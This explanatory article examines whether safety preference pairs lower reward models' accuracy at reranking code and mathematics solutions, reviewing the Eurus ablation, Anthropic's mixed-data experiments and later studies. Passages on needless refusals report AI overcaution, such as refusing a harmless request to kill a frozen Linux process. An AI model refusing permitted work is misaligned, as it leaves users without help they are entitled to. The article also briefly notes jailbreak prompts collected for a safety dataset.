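# Does safety preference data make reward models worse at choosing correct code and mathematics?

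## How a reward model is trained and used to pick an answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person, another AI system or an automatic check has marked one answer as better. Training adjusts the reward model until it usually gives the better answer the higher score. Reward models became widespread as one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe when ChatGPT was released. Developers fine-tuned a language model on sample instructions and answers, trained a reward model on comparisons, and then trained the language model further to produce answers that the reward model scored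 highly.

A reward model can also be used without changing the language model. A developer samples several answers to the same problem, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is called reranking, or best-of-N sampling. It suits code and mathematics, where a language model often solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others. The language model that writes the answers is called the answering model here and the policy in technical papers.

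The same reward model usually has to handle many kinds of prompt, so its training data mixes ordinary chat, code, mathematics and requests that raise safety concerns.

### Preference pairs and their labels

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Most training sets keep only these labels, not how strongly workers preferred the chosen answer. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic let workers state the strength of their preferences when collecting comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used this information only to discard the weakest preferences, and gave all the remaining pairs equal weight.

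For chat, preference labels are opinions. Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a language model and, at each turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The workers mostly used their own idea of "helpful", and the team did not expect them to check facts. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. AI judges are a cheaper source of labels. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on 270,000 pairs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had picked the better answer.

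Code and mathematics allow a different kind of label because answers can be checked for correctness. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled a solution correct if it reached the known final answer. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, used mathematics, coding and logic problems with known solutions to build 220,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer for their Eurus models. They left one coding dataset out of the pairs because it had neither tests nor reference solutions, and they did not consider an AI judge a reliable enough substitute.

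These labels are cleaner than opinions, but they can still be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues' rule counts a solution as correct if it reaches the right number, even through faulty reasoning. A program that passes its tests may still fail on an untested input, and for some of the Eurus coding problems the tests were twelve inputs written by GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues also took the correct and incorrect answers in a pair from different language models to make the data more varied. They discarded code with syntax errors so that the reward model could not learn to spot wrong answers by those errors alone, but it could still learn to rely on differences in style between the source models.

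A safety pair is a preference pair in which the better answer is the safer one, or the one that avoids a needless refusal. In an example of the first kind from Malik and colleagues' benchmark, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The chosen answer declines and mentions infection and scarring, and the rejected answers give instructions. In the second kind, the request only sounds harmful. If a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a Linux machine, the chosen answer gives the command and the rejected one refuses. Developers need both kinds because, as Bai and colleagues point out, too much emphasis on avoiding harm produces "safe" responses that don't help the user. For their own safety data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and select the *more harmful* response at each turn, so training should treat the selected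 response as rejected.

A safety label therefore depends on a judgement about the request. In the tattoo-gun pair, a short refusal is preferred to a fluent, detailed and technically accurate answer, whereas any correct solution to a mathematics problem would be preferred to a refusal.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

To learn from these pairs, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a method for paired comparisons in 1952; analysts have used it to rank sports teams. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that item *i* beats item *j* is *i*'s strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

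P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for the reward model that makes the observed preferences as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the chosen answer scores 1.2 more than the rejected one, the predicted preference is 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77, and the loss is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rejected answer scores 1.2 more, the prediction falls to 0.23 and the loss rises to 1.46.

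After each batch of pairs, the training procedure adjusts the reward model's weights slightly to lower the loss. Each pair's contribution to the adjustment is proportional to one minus the predicted preference, so the wrongly ordered pair in this example contributes more than three times as much as the correctly ordered one (0.77 against 0.23). Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. Safety pairs and mathematics pairs adjust the same weights, which is why safety data could affect mathematics scores.

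The meaning of 0.77 depends on the label. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) spell out the assumptions that every answer has a fixed true value, that each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Under these assumptions, a prediction of 0.77 for a chat answer is a forecast that about 77% of annotators would choose it. Bai and colleagues tested such forecasts on held-out comparisons and found them very accurate for a model trained only on helpfulness data, and slightly under-confident for one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data. When a mathematics pair has a verified answer, the label doesn't depend on annotators' preferences, so 0.77 is better read as the model's confidence that it has ranked the pair correctly.

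### Reranking, step by step

One mathematics item in Malik and colleagues' benchmark asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The triangle is acute and scalene, because all three angles are below 90° and no two are equal. The item comes with four answers from language models, one of them correct. Suppose a single answering model produced all four, and a reward model gave them the scores below, which are invented for illustration.

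| Candidate | Conclusion | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Acute scalene | Yes | 2.1 |
| B | Obtuse, because 80° is "greater than 90°" | No | 0.9 |
| C | Obtuse, because 80° is the largest angle | No | 0.4 |
| D | Obtuse, because one angle exceeds 90° | No | −0.6 |

The reward model scores each candidate separately, given the question but not the "Correct?" column. The program then returns the candidate with the highest score, here A. Reranking accuracy is the share of problems in a test set for which the returned answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues measured this for school mathematics in 2021, with 100 candidates per problem. They trained their scoring model, which they called a verifier, to predict correctness instead of learning from pairs, but used its scores in the same way.

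A reranking result can be compared with the accuracy of a random pick and with pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the N sampled answers is correct. In the triangle example, a random pick among the four answers is right one time in four, while the problem counts in full towards pass@4. Pass@N is an upper limit, because no reward model can select a correct answer that the answering model never wrote. A random pick is only a baseline, which a reward model would match on average if its scores were unrelated to correctness. A reward model that has learned anything useful should therefore score between the baseline and pass@N.

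Yuan and colleagues published all the numbers needed here for answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open language model. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python programming tasks, GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains competition math problems. Eurus-RM-7B is their own reward model, and Starling-RM-34B is a larger one from another group. Each figure is the percentage of problems solved with 16 answers per problem.

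| Test set | Random pick | Starling-RM-34B | Eurus-RM-7B | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 39.6 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 92.7 |
| MBPP | 30.1 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | 40.2 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 80.4 |
| MATH | 8.5 | 7.7 | 17.3 | 35.5 |

Most of the room between baseline and ceiling is still empty. On HumanEval, reranking with Eurus-RM-7B gained about 7 points of a possible 53.

On MATH, Starling-RM-34B did worse than picking at random. The gap is small with 16 answers per problem, but with two, Starling scored 6.5% and the random pick 11.5%. Pass@2, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, was 16.9%. A random pick gets every problem on which both answers are correct and, on average, half of those on which exactly one is, so both must have been correct on about 6.1% of problems (twice 11.5, minus 16.9) and exactly one on about 10.8%. A reward model that chose the wrong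 answer whenever exactly one was correct would still score 6.1%, so Starling's 6.5% is close to the lowest possible score. The estimate is rough, since the random-pick score falls from 11.5% with two answers to 8.5% with sixteen, when its expected value should not change. Still, uninformative scores would not have done this badly, so Starling's scores must have tracked some feature that was more common in the wrong answers.

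### Only the order within a prompt counts

Suppose someone retrains the reward model and every score for the triangle problem drops by 3, so that A to D now score −0.9, −2.1, −2.6 and −3.6. A still has the highest score, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the differences between them. Doubling all the scores, or transforming them in any other way that preserves their order, would not change which answer is chosen either. Sun and colleagues base their analysis on this point. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly to choose good ones.

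The Bradley-Terry loss has the same property. Both answers in an ordinary preference pair belong to one prompt, so a constant added to all the scores for that prompt cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Training on such pairs therefore does not directly make scores comparable across prompts. A score of 2.1 for a geometry answer and 5.0 for a polite refusal does not mean that the geometry answer is worse.

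Yuan and colleagues added two terms to the loss for their correct/incorrect pairs, −log sigmoid(r(chosen)) and −log sigmoid(−r(rejected)). These terms shrink as the correct answer's score rises above zero and the incorrect one's falls below it. They reasoned that chat preferences are relative, since many answers can be good, whereas a reasoning problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones. With the added terms, adding the same constant to every score changes the training loss, but it still doesn't change which answer scores highest after training.

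Safety data could therefore lower a reward model's scores for all mathematics answers without changing which answer is picked in reranking. It would do damage if it moved a wrong answer above a correct one at the top of the order. If A's score fell from 2.1 to 0.8 while the others stayed the same, B would win with 0.9 and a solved problem would become a failed one. If C and D changed places, the model would still pick the same answer.

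### Scalar and generative reward models

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning they output a single number. Developers usually make one by adding a small layer to a trained language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the last word of the answer into a score. Scoring a candidate takes one pass through the network, so reranking takes little compute even with many candidates, but the model gives no explanation for the score.

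A generative reward model instead writes an assessment that ends in a verdict or a rating, which a program then extracts. Its input is the question, one or more answers and usually some instructions for judging. In *Libra* (2025), the model reads several answers together and writes a rating for each. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), also describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instructs its model to sort each prompt into "reasoning" or "chat", with safety questions under chat. For a reasoning prompt, the model solves the problem itself and checks the two answers against its solution; for a chat prompt, it first writes criteria for a good answer. According to another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), generative models handle data unlike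 their training data better than scalar models do. They also need more computation, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) calls the amount substantial when the written reasoning is elaborate.

To test either type of reward model, researchers can train one model on chat, code and mathematics pairs, train another on the same data plus safety pairs, and have both rerank the same candidate solutions. Yuan and colleagues did roughly this with a scalar model and reported that the safety pairs hurt performance. The more general question is whether adding safety pairs changes which solution ranks first, and whether it does so more often for the worse.

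## The case that safety data lowers reranking accuracy

The claim that safety data harms reranking comes from one experiment, which Yuan and colleagues published in April 2024 in their work on the Eurus models. In this ablation, they trained one reward model on reasoning, chat and safety pairs and another without the safety pairs, then used both to rerank solutions from the same answering model. The reward model trained without safety pairs generally picked correct solutions more often on three of the four test sets.

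This result is the most direct evidence for the claim because the experiment measured reranking itself and changed only the safety data. However, the result takes up two sentences and a few rows of a table in an appendix, and newer models have long surpassed the ones involved.

### The training data

The reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, started from Mistral-7B, an open language model from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 287,000 correct solutions to reasoning problems and 112,000 general instruction and chat examples. They then trained the result as a scalar reward model on about 803,000 preference pairs, in a single pass.

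| Dataset | Type of prompt | Pairs | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract, multi-turn | Mathematics, code, logic | 220,000 | 27% |
| UltraInteract, single-turn | Mathematics, code, logic | 240,000 | 30% |
| UltraFeedback | General chat | 340,000 | 42% |
| UltraSafety | Harmful requests | 3,000 | 0.4% |

The team built its UltraInteract dataset from problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve. A language model broke each problem into steps and wrote a solution. A Python interpreter ran any code and reported whether the answer was right, and GPT-4, which had the reference answer, explained the mistakes. After a wrong attempt, the model tried again, for up to five turns. The team paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one at each turn to make the 220,000 multi-turn pairs, of which about 113,000 were mathematics, 97,000 code and 10,000 logic. For the 240,000 single-turn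 pairs, the team matched correct attempts with incorrect ones from other turns on the same problem.

UltraInteract includes problems from GSM8K and MATH, two of the four test sets, but none from HumanEval or MBPP. The mathematics tests therefore resemble the training data more closely than the coding tests do, although the team removed any GSM8K or MATH problem that shared eight consecutive words or symbols with a test problem.

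The safety pairs came from UltraSafety, a dataset that Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) created because UltraFeedback had no safety data. They introduced it in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, a study of trade-offs between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in answering models. They started with 1,000 harmful instructions from two existing collections and used a language model to generate 2,000 more. They also screened published jailbreak prompts, which are texts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and kept 830. Each instruction came with one of these prompts and four answers from a pool of 16 models with different levels of safety training. GPT-4 rated each answer as harmless or harmful. Yuan and colleagues, whose team shares several members with Guo's, used one pair per instruction.

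UltraSafety covers only part of what developers mean by safety data. All its instructions are harmful, so it has no pairs in which the better answer helps with a request that only sounds dangerous. The ratings also don't measure usefulness, so a vague or irrelevant answer counts as good if it is harmless. Training on such pairs doesn't directly teach a reward model when a refusal is a mistake. The ablation can't show whether a more balanced safety dataset would have the same effect on reranking.

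### The loss

Yuan and colleagues applied their two extra loss terms, which push the scores of correct answers above zero and those of incorrect answers below it, only to pairs from UltraInteract. For chat and safety pairs, they used only the Bradley-Terry term. In the later conference version of their paper, they tested the extra terms on chat data and found that the terms made the reward model worse at ranking test pairs of every type, including safety.

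This choice gives each reasoning pair more influence over training. When both answers in a pair score 0, the Bradley-Terry term pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down, each with a strength of 0.5. For a reasoning pair, the extra terms add another 0.5 in each direction, which doubles the push. The difference can be larger later in training. If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one 2, the Bradley-Terry term pushes the incorrect answer's score down with a strength of only 0.27, because the correct answer already scores higher. The extra term for incorrect answers adds 0.88, because the incorrect answer's score is still above zero.

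If every answer started with a score of 0, the 3,000 safety pairs would supply about 0.24% of the training signal at the start, less than their 0.4% share of the data. Their share of the signal could grow as the reward model learned the other pairs, but a large effect on mathematics and code would still be surprising.

### Reranking with and without the safety pairs

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 generated the candidate solutions, and each reward model chose one of 2, 4, 8 or 16 candidates for each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct. A positive change means removing the safety pairs raised this percentage.

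| Test set | Reward model | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | With UltraSafety | 44.5 | 45.7 | 47.6 | 47.0 |
| | Without | 45.7 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| | Change | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| MBPP | With UltraSafety | 39.3 | 42.6 | 43.4 | 43.9 |
| | Without | 39.3 | 41.1 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| | Change | 0.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| GSM8K | With UltraSafety | 49.8 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
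| | Without | 49.4 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| | Change | −0.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| MATH | With UltraSafety | 14.3 | 16.2 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| | Without | 14.5 | 16.6 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| | Change | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that "Modeling safety hurts reranking performance in reasoning". They added that the version without UltraSafety was more accurate "except on MBPP", but they overlooked the small drop on GSM8K with two candidates. They didn't suggest a reason for the effect or for the exception.

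Removing the safety pairs raised accuracy in 11 of the 16 comparisons, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. The average gain was about 0.4 points overall and about 1 point with 16 candidates. The comparisons are not independent, since they all use the same two reward models.

The evidence for a real loss is strongest on HumanEval. Picking at random from 16 candidates solved 39.6% of the problems. Reranking improved on that by 11.0 points without the safety pairs and 7.4 with them, so on these figures the safety data removed about a third of the benefit. With the safety pairs, Eurus-RM-7B did worse at 2, 4 and 8 candidates than Starling-RM-34B, a reward model almost five times its size. Without them, it matched Starling at 4 and 8 candidates and led by almost 5 points at 16.

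The gap generally widened as the number of candidates grew on HumanEval and GSM8K, but not on MBPP or MATH. A reward model that overrates certain wrong answers would produce this pattern, because a larger set is more likely to include one of them. With the safety pairs, HumanEval accuracy fell slightly between 8 and 16 candidates, although pass@N rose from 88.4% to 92.7%.

The average depends heavily on HumanEval. Across the other three test sets, removing the safety pairs lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points on average. HumanEval and MBPP both consist of short Python tasks, yet accuracy rose on one and fell on the other, so the results don't support a general claim about code. The largest change on MATH was 0.4 points.

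A further reason for caution about the 3.6-point gap on HumanEval is that, with 16 candidates, Yuan and colleagues' full model also scored below two versions trained on all the data but with part of the loss removed. The full model scored 47.0%, against 50.0% for the version without the extra terms and 48.2% for the version without the Bradley-Terry term. The full model's score may therefore simply have been low on that test. In favour of the safety explanation, removing the safety pairs improved HumanEval accuracy at every number of candidates, whereas both changes to the loss lowered it with 4 and 8 candidates. The published table has no error bars or repeated training runs, so it can't show whether differences of this size exceed chance.

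### What removing the chat data did

A simpler explanation would be that any data unrelated to reasoning gets in the way. Yuan and colleagues also trained a reward model without either UltraSafety or UltraFeedback, leaving only the reasoning pairs. These are the results with 16 candidates:

| Training pairs | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 46.3 | 35.3 | 57.2 | 17.4 |
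| Reasoning and chat | 50.6 | 42.9 | 58.7 | 17.5 |
| Reasoning, chat and safety | 47.0 | 43.9 | 57.3 | 17.3 |

Chat data clearly helped. After the safety pairs were removed, removing the chat data too lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 46.3% on HumanEval and from 42.9% to 35.3% on MBPP. Across all 16 comparisons, accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points, more than five times the average gain from removing the safety pairs. A reward model presumably learns something from chat pairs that helps it judge solutions, perhaps how to tell whether an answer does what the prompt asked. If safety pairs do harm reranking, it cannot be simply because they are not about mathematics or code, since chat pairs are not either.

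On HumanEval and GSM8K, adding 3,000 safety pairs reversed most of the gains from 340,000 chat pairs. HumanEval rose by 4.3 points with the chat data and then fell by 3.6 with the safety data, while GSM8K rose by 1.5 and then fell by 1.4. Averaged over all 16 comparisons, each safety pair had about 20 times the effect of a chat pair, in the opposite direction. This difference may be real, since the first few thousand examples of a new kind can change a model more than later ones, but chance variation between training runs could also produce a ratio like this.

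Yuan and colleagues did not report a model trained on reasoning and safety pairs without chat data, so the experiment can't show whether safety pairs lower reranking accuracy on their own or only by interfering with what a reward model learns from chat data. Based on these results, a developer who wants the best reranker for code and mathematics would keep the chat data and consider leaving out the safety data.

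Yuan and colleagues nevertheless kept the safety pairs in Eurus-RM-7B. They were building a general reward model, and in the main text they describe mixing the datasets as a way to balance its abilities. As intended, adding the safety pairs raised accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels, from 67.7% to 80.7%. Accuracy on the reasoning section rose too.

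### The conference version

A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Yuan and colleagues replaced their largest answering model and added one based on Llama-3-8B. They also rebuilt UltraInteract with open models and retrained the Llama-based model on it. But the reranking table has the same numbers as in April 2024, with the same conclusion, the same exception for MBPP and still no explanation, so the conference version does not add a second test of the original result.

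Some figures for the same reward models did change between the two versions of the paper. Both report how often each reward model agreed with the human preference labels in Auto-J Eval, a set of answer pairs. In the April 2024 version, removing the safety pairs lowered agreement from 67.5% to 66.7% on code and from 62.5% to 61.1% on mathematics. In the conference version, removing them left agreement on code unchanged at 87.5% and raised agreement on mathematics from 82.5% to 90.0%.

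The revised figures probably rest on very few examples, although they look like better support for the claim. The mathematics percentages fit a test of 72 pairs in the first version and 40 in the second. If so, the model trained without the safety data judged one fewer pair correctly in the first version and three more in the second. Because the effect changes direction between versions of the test, it adds little to the reranking table.

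### Related experiments

No one appears to have published a repeat of this ablation, in which reward models trained with and without safety pairs rerank the same code and mathematics solutions. Later studies have tested related questions.

*DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed a reward model's reasoning ability instead of its safety data. Lin and colleagues averaged the weights of a reward model trained on UltraFeedback with those of language models specialised in mathematics or code. With 16 candidates per problem, merging with either of two mathematics models raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.3% to 40–41%. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell by about 1 point, and the paper reported no significant loss outside reasoning.

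Their experiment is only a weak test of whether safety and reasoning conflict. It added reasoning ability and measured the effect on safety, whereas the Eurus ablation measured the effect of safety data on reasoning. The original reward model also had little safety ability to lose. It had been trained on no dedicated safety data and was right on only 44.6% of the safety pairs, where guessing would get about 50%.

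Two other studies removed or added safety training but measured pairwise accuracy, meaning how often a reward model prefers the better answer in a labelled pair. *Think Twice* (2025) tested leaving out one training dataset at a time. Removing Skywork, the only dataset with safety examples, lowered the score on the RMB benchmark by 5.0 points, the largest drop among the removals the paper describes. Skywork also contains other kinds of pairs, so the drop can't be attributed to safety data alone, and the score doesn't show what happened to reranking. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of generative reward models, found that adding safety training after mathematics and code lowered accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs by 1.34 points, while accuracy on code rose slightly.

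*Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (2025) comes closest to testing actual selection. It trained a ranking model only on safety data, then used it to choose among ten answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a stronger answering model than the one in the Eurus experiment, gave to each MATH problem. The chosen answers were about as accurate as Qwen's default ones, with differences of around 0.2 points depending on the safety dataset. A preference for safe answers evidently didn't make this ranker favour wrong solutions. But the ranker had never learned to judge mathematics, so the experiment could not show whether safety training would damage a reward model that had.

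## The case that one reward model can learn safety and reasoning together

Yuan and colleagues mixed datasets to balance their reward model's abilities. The argument for this is that safety and correctness matter on different prompts, such as a request for a tattoo-gun guide and a triangle problem. A reward model that can tell these prompts apart can apply a different standard to each, so it should not lose accuracy on either. On this view, any real loss in the Eurus experiment comes from using a small model or a poorly balanced dataset, and a developer who leaves out safety data gives up a lot of safety accuracy for a small gain elsewhere.

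### Why separate prompts need not conflict

If a reward model could set its scores for each prompt independently, it would minimise its total loss by minimising the loss on each prompt separately. Adding safety prompts would then leave the best scores for mathematics answers unchanged. But all preference pairs adjust the same weights, so the argument depends on how well the model can limit what it learns from safety pairs to the prompts where it applies.

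As a toy example, suppose a reward model measures only whether an answer is detailed (1) or a bare refusal (0), and multiplies this number by a weight *w* to get a score. No single weight works for all requests, because *w* must be positive for the detailed answer to win on ordinary requests and negative for the refusal to win on harmful ones.

Now suppose the model also detects whether a request is harmful, with *h* = 1 if it is and *h* = 0 if not, and uses this formula:

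score = detail × (1 − 2h).

A detailed answer now scores 1 on an ordinary request and −1 on a harmful one, while a refusal always scores 0, so the model ranks both kinds of pair correctly. On a mathematics problem *h* is 0, so the safety rule has no effect. A real reward model has to learn *h* from examples and will get it partly wrong, so only experiments can show how much the safety rule affects its scores on such problems.

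### Anthropic's experiments with mixed data

The original evidence comes from Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, and the harmlessness share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers tested each model on both kinds of comparison.

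Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, so they had learned a preference that was wrong for the other kind of prompt, like the toy model with a single weight. A reward model trained only to prefer helpful answers tends to prefer answers that help with harmful requests, so dropping safety data wouldn't leave it neutral about those requests.

Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons learned both preferences. Larger models were more accurate on both tests and depended less on the exact proportions. Their average accuracy rose steeply once the mixture included some of each kind, then changed little across the middle of the range. This result is more impressive because the total number of comparisons was fixed, so each harmlessness comparison replaced a helpfulness comparison, whereas the Eurus experiment added safety pairs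 to the reasoning pairs.

In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues changed the weight of the harmlessness loss instead of the amount of data. Raising this weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest. If the same trend holds for safety and reasoning, repeating the Eurus ablation with a reward model much larger than 7 billion parameters should produce a smaller drop in reasoning accuracy.

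Bai and colleagues suggested that their reward models may first classify the prompt and then score the answer by the standard that fits it. Another of their experiments makes the first step plausible. They measured how far a language model's internal state on each prompt was from its typical state on helpfulness prompts. In the 52-billion-parameter model, a random harmful prompt was further away than a random ordinary one about 85% of the time, even though the method used no harmful examples. With ten harmful examples, the figure was 94% for that model and 86% for the smallest. Even small models therefore have the information needed to sort prompts, although the experiment did not show that reward models use it. Mathematics problems look less like harmful requests than ordinary chat does, so they should be easier to tell apart from them.

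Some newer reward models visibly use different criteria for safety and coding prompts. BR-RM, the generative reward model that NVIDIA researchers introduced in *Think Twice*, picks one to three criteria from a fixed list before it compares two answers. On RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels, it picked safety awareness for 91% of safety prompts and implementation capability for 94% of coding prompts. But BR-RM is instructed to choose criteria, while a scalar model would have to learn the same division from its training pairs alone.

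### Summarisation, coding and correctness

Bai and colleagues also tested whether their training was compatible with specialised skills. The paper's abstract mentions summarisation and Python coding together, but only the summarisation result concerns reward models.

For summarisation, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets: their own helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, human comparisons of summaries, and a combination of the two. Large models trained on the combination were as accurate on each test as models trained for that test alone. Bai and colleagues concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unusual, and that a reward model can learn to judge other skills without getting worse at judging either. Like the Eurus ablation, the experiment tested whether one model can learn both a skill and safety. But the labels were people's opinions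 of summaries, and judging a summary may be quite different from finding an error in a proof.

Bai and colleagues tested how RLHF affects answering models that write code. They fine-tuned language models on Python code, then trained them further with RLHF, using reward models whose preference data contained very little code. On HumanEval, this lowered the accuracy of small answering models and raised that of larger ones. The largest model improved whether it had one attempt per problem or 100. The gains were modest, and adding a few coding examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better. The reward models never had to choose between competing programs, so the result doesn't directly show how well they would rerank code.

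Safety also conflicts less directly with correctness than with helpfulness. Helpfulness and harmlessness labels often disagree about whether an answer should do what the user asked. On a mathematics problem, both candidate answers usually attempt the task, and the reward model has to identify which one contains a mistake. A preference for refusing harmful requests doesn't favour either candidate. A model that can learn two opposed preferences should more easily learn two that are different but not opposed.

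This reasoning has a gap. Telling a refusal from a set of instructions is easy, so a model can get it right even if its scores are somewhat off. But two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ by one sign, and a small change in their scores could put the wrong one first. Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness can't rule this out because they don't clearly separate correctness from helpfulness. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts, and *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) counts reasoning tasks as part of helpfulness.

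One small result from 2022 does bear on correctness. Bai and colleagues tested their largest mixed-data reward model on comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was confidently wrong on three, each time preferring a thorough but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it strongly preferred an account of US presidential elections with the wrong number of electors to a reply that admitted not knowing. If harmlessness data had taught the model to favour cautious answers everywhere, it should have preferred the admissions of ignorance. Three examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the model's main problem with factual questions was that it overrated fluent but wrong answers.

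### Changing the safety labels

A more recent experiment, in *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), changed the safety labels in a training set and measured mathematics and code separately. The researchers trained reward models on about 186,000 real exchanges with chatbots, using ratings instead of preference pairs. They used a language model to convert the user's next message into a rating of the chatbot's answer, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

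This method has a weakness on harmful requests, because users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses. Peng and colleagues therefore used a language model to find such complaints and correct about 572 ratings, or 0.3% of the data, a step they called "refusal validation". In a separate step, "feedback mining", they recovered about 12,000 positive ratings from messages that the first pass had classed as ambiguous. They then retrained their 4-billion-parameter reward model without one step, without the other, and without both. The table gives the model's pairwise accuracy, in percent, on the medium-difficulty version of RM-Bench.

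| Type of prompt | Both steps | No refusal validation | No feedback mining | Neither step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 79.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 77.0 |
| Mathematics | 75.6 | 74.6 | 73.6 | 74.5 |
| Code | 65.8 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Harmful request | 90.4 | 28.5 | 68.3 | 39.7 |
| Harmless request that sounds harmful | 72.0 | 97.0 | 77.5 | 95.5 |

Without refusal validation, the reward model learned to score refusals lower in general. Its accuracy on harmful requests fell by 62 points, while its accuracy on harmless requests that sound harmful rose by 25. Its accuracy fell by one point on mathematics and one point on code. RM-Bench has 529 mathematics prompts and 228 coding prompts, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), so one point is about five mathematics prompts or two coding prompts.

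Removing the corrections lowered accuracy on both mathematics and code, whereas it should have raised accuracy if labels that favour refusals interfered with reasoning. The last two columns of the table also differ only in refusal validation, and there removing it raised accuracy on mathematics by 0.9 points and lowered accuracy on code by 0.7. The effect on mathematics changed direction depending on the rest of the data, which suggests that it was close to zero. The effects on safety had the same direction in both comparisons and were many times larger. This is the best recent evidence that a reward model's treatment of refusals can change drastically while its judgement of mathematics and code stays almost the same.

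However, the experiment mainly compares correct with incorrect safety labels, rather than training with and without safety data, because Peng and colleagues attribute the fall on harmful requests to valid refusals that kept their negative ratings. If safety examples use up some of a model's capacity whatever their labels, they would have done so in all four versions. Peng and colleagues also reported the effects of the two data steps only on RM-Bench, where they measured pairwise accuracy, although they evaluated their finished models on a correctness benchmark that involves choosing the best of several answers.

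### Removing or adding a whole safety dataset

When NVIDIA's researchers removed Skywork, BR-RM's source of safety examples, from the training mixture, the overall RMB score fell by 5.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 5.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. On RM-Bench, both models lost 0.8 points. Skywork had about 80,000 pairs, compared with 8,000 in the specialised code set and 10,000 in the mathematics set.

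These figures show little about how safety data affects reasoning. Half of the overall RMB score comes from harmlessness tests, so an average drop of about 10 points on those tests alone would account for the 5-point fall in the total when Skywork was removed. Skywork's non-safety pairs, which cover instruction following and reasoning quality, may also explain part of the drop. Removing HelpSteer3, a general dataset with human labels, lowered the RMB scores by 3.8 and 4.4 points, not much less than removing Skywork did.

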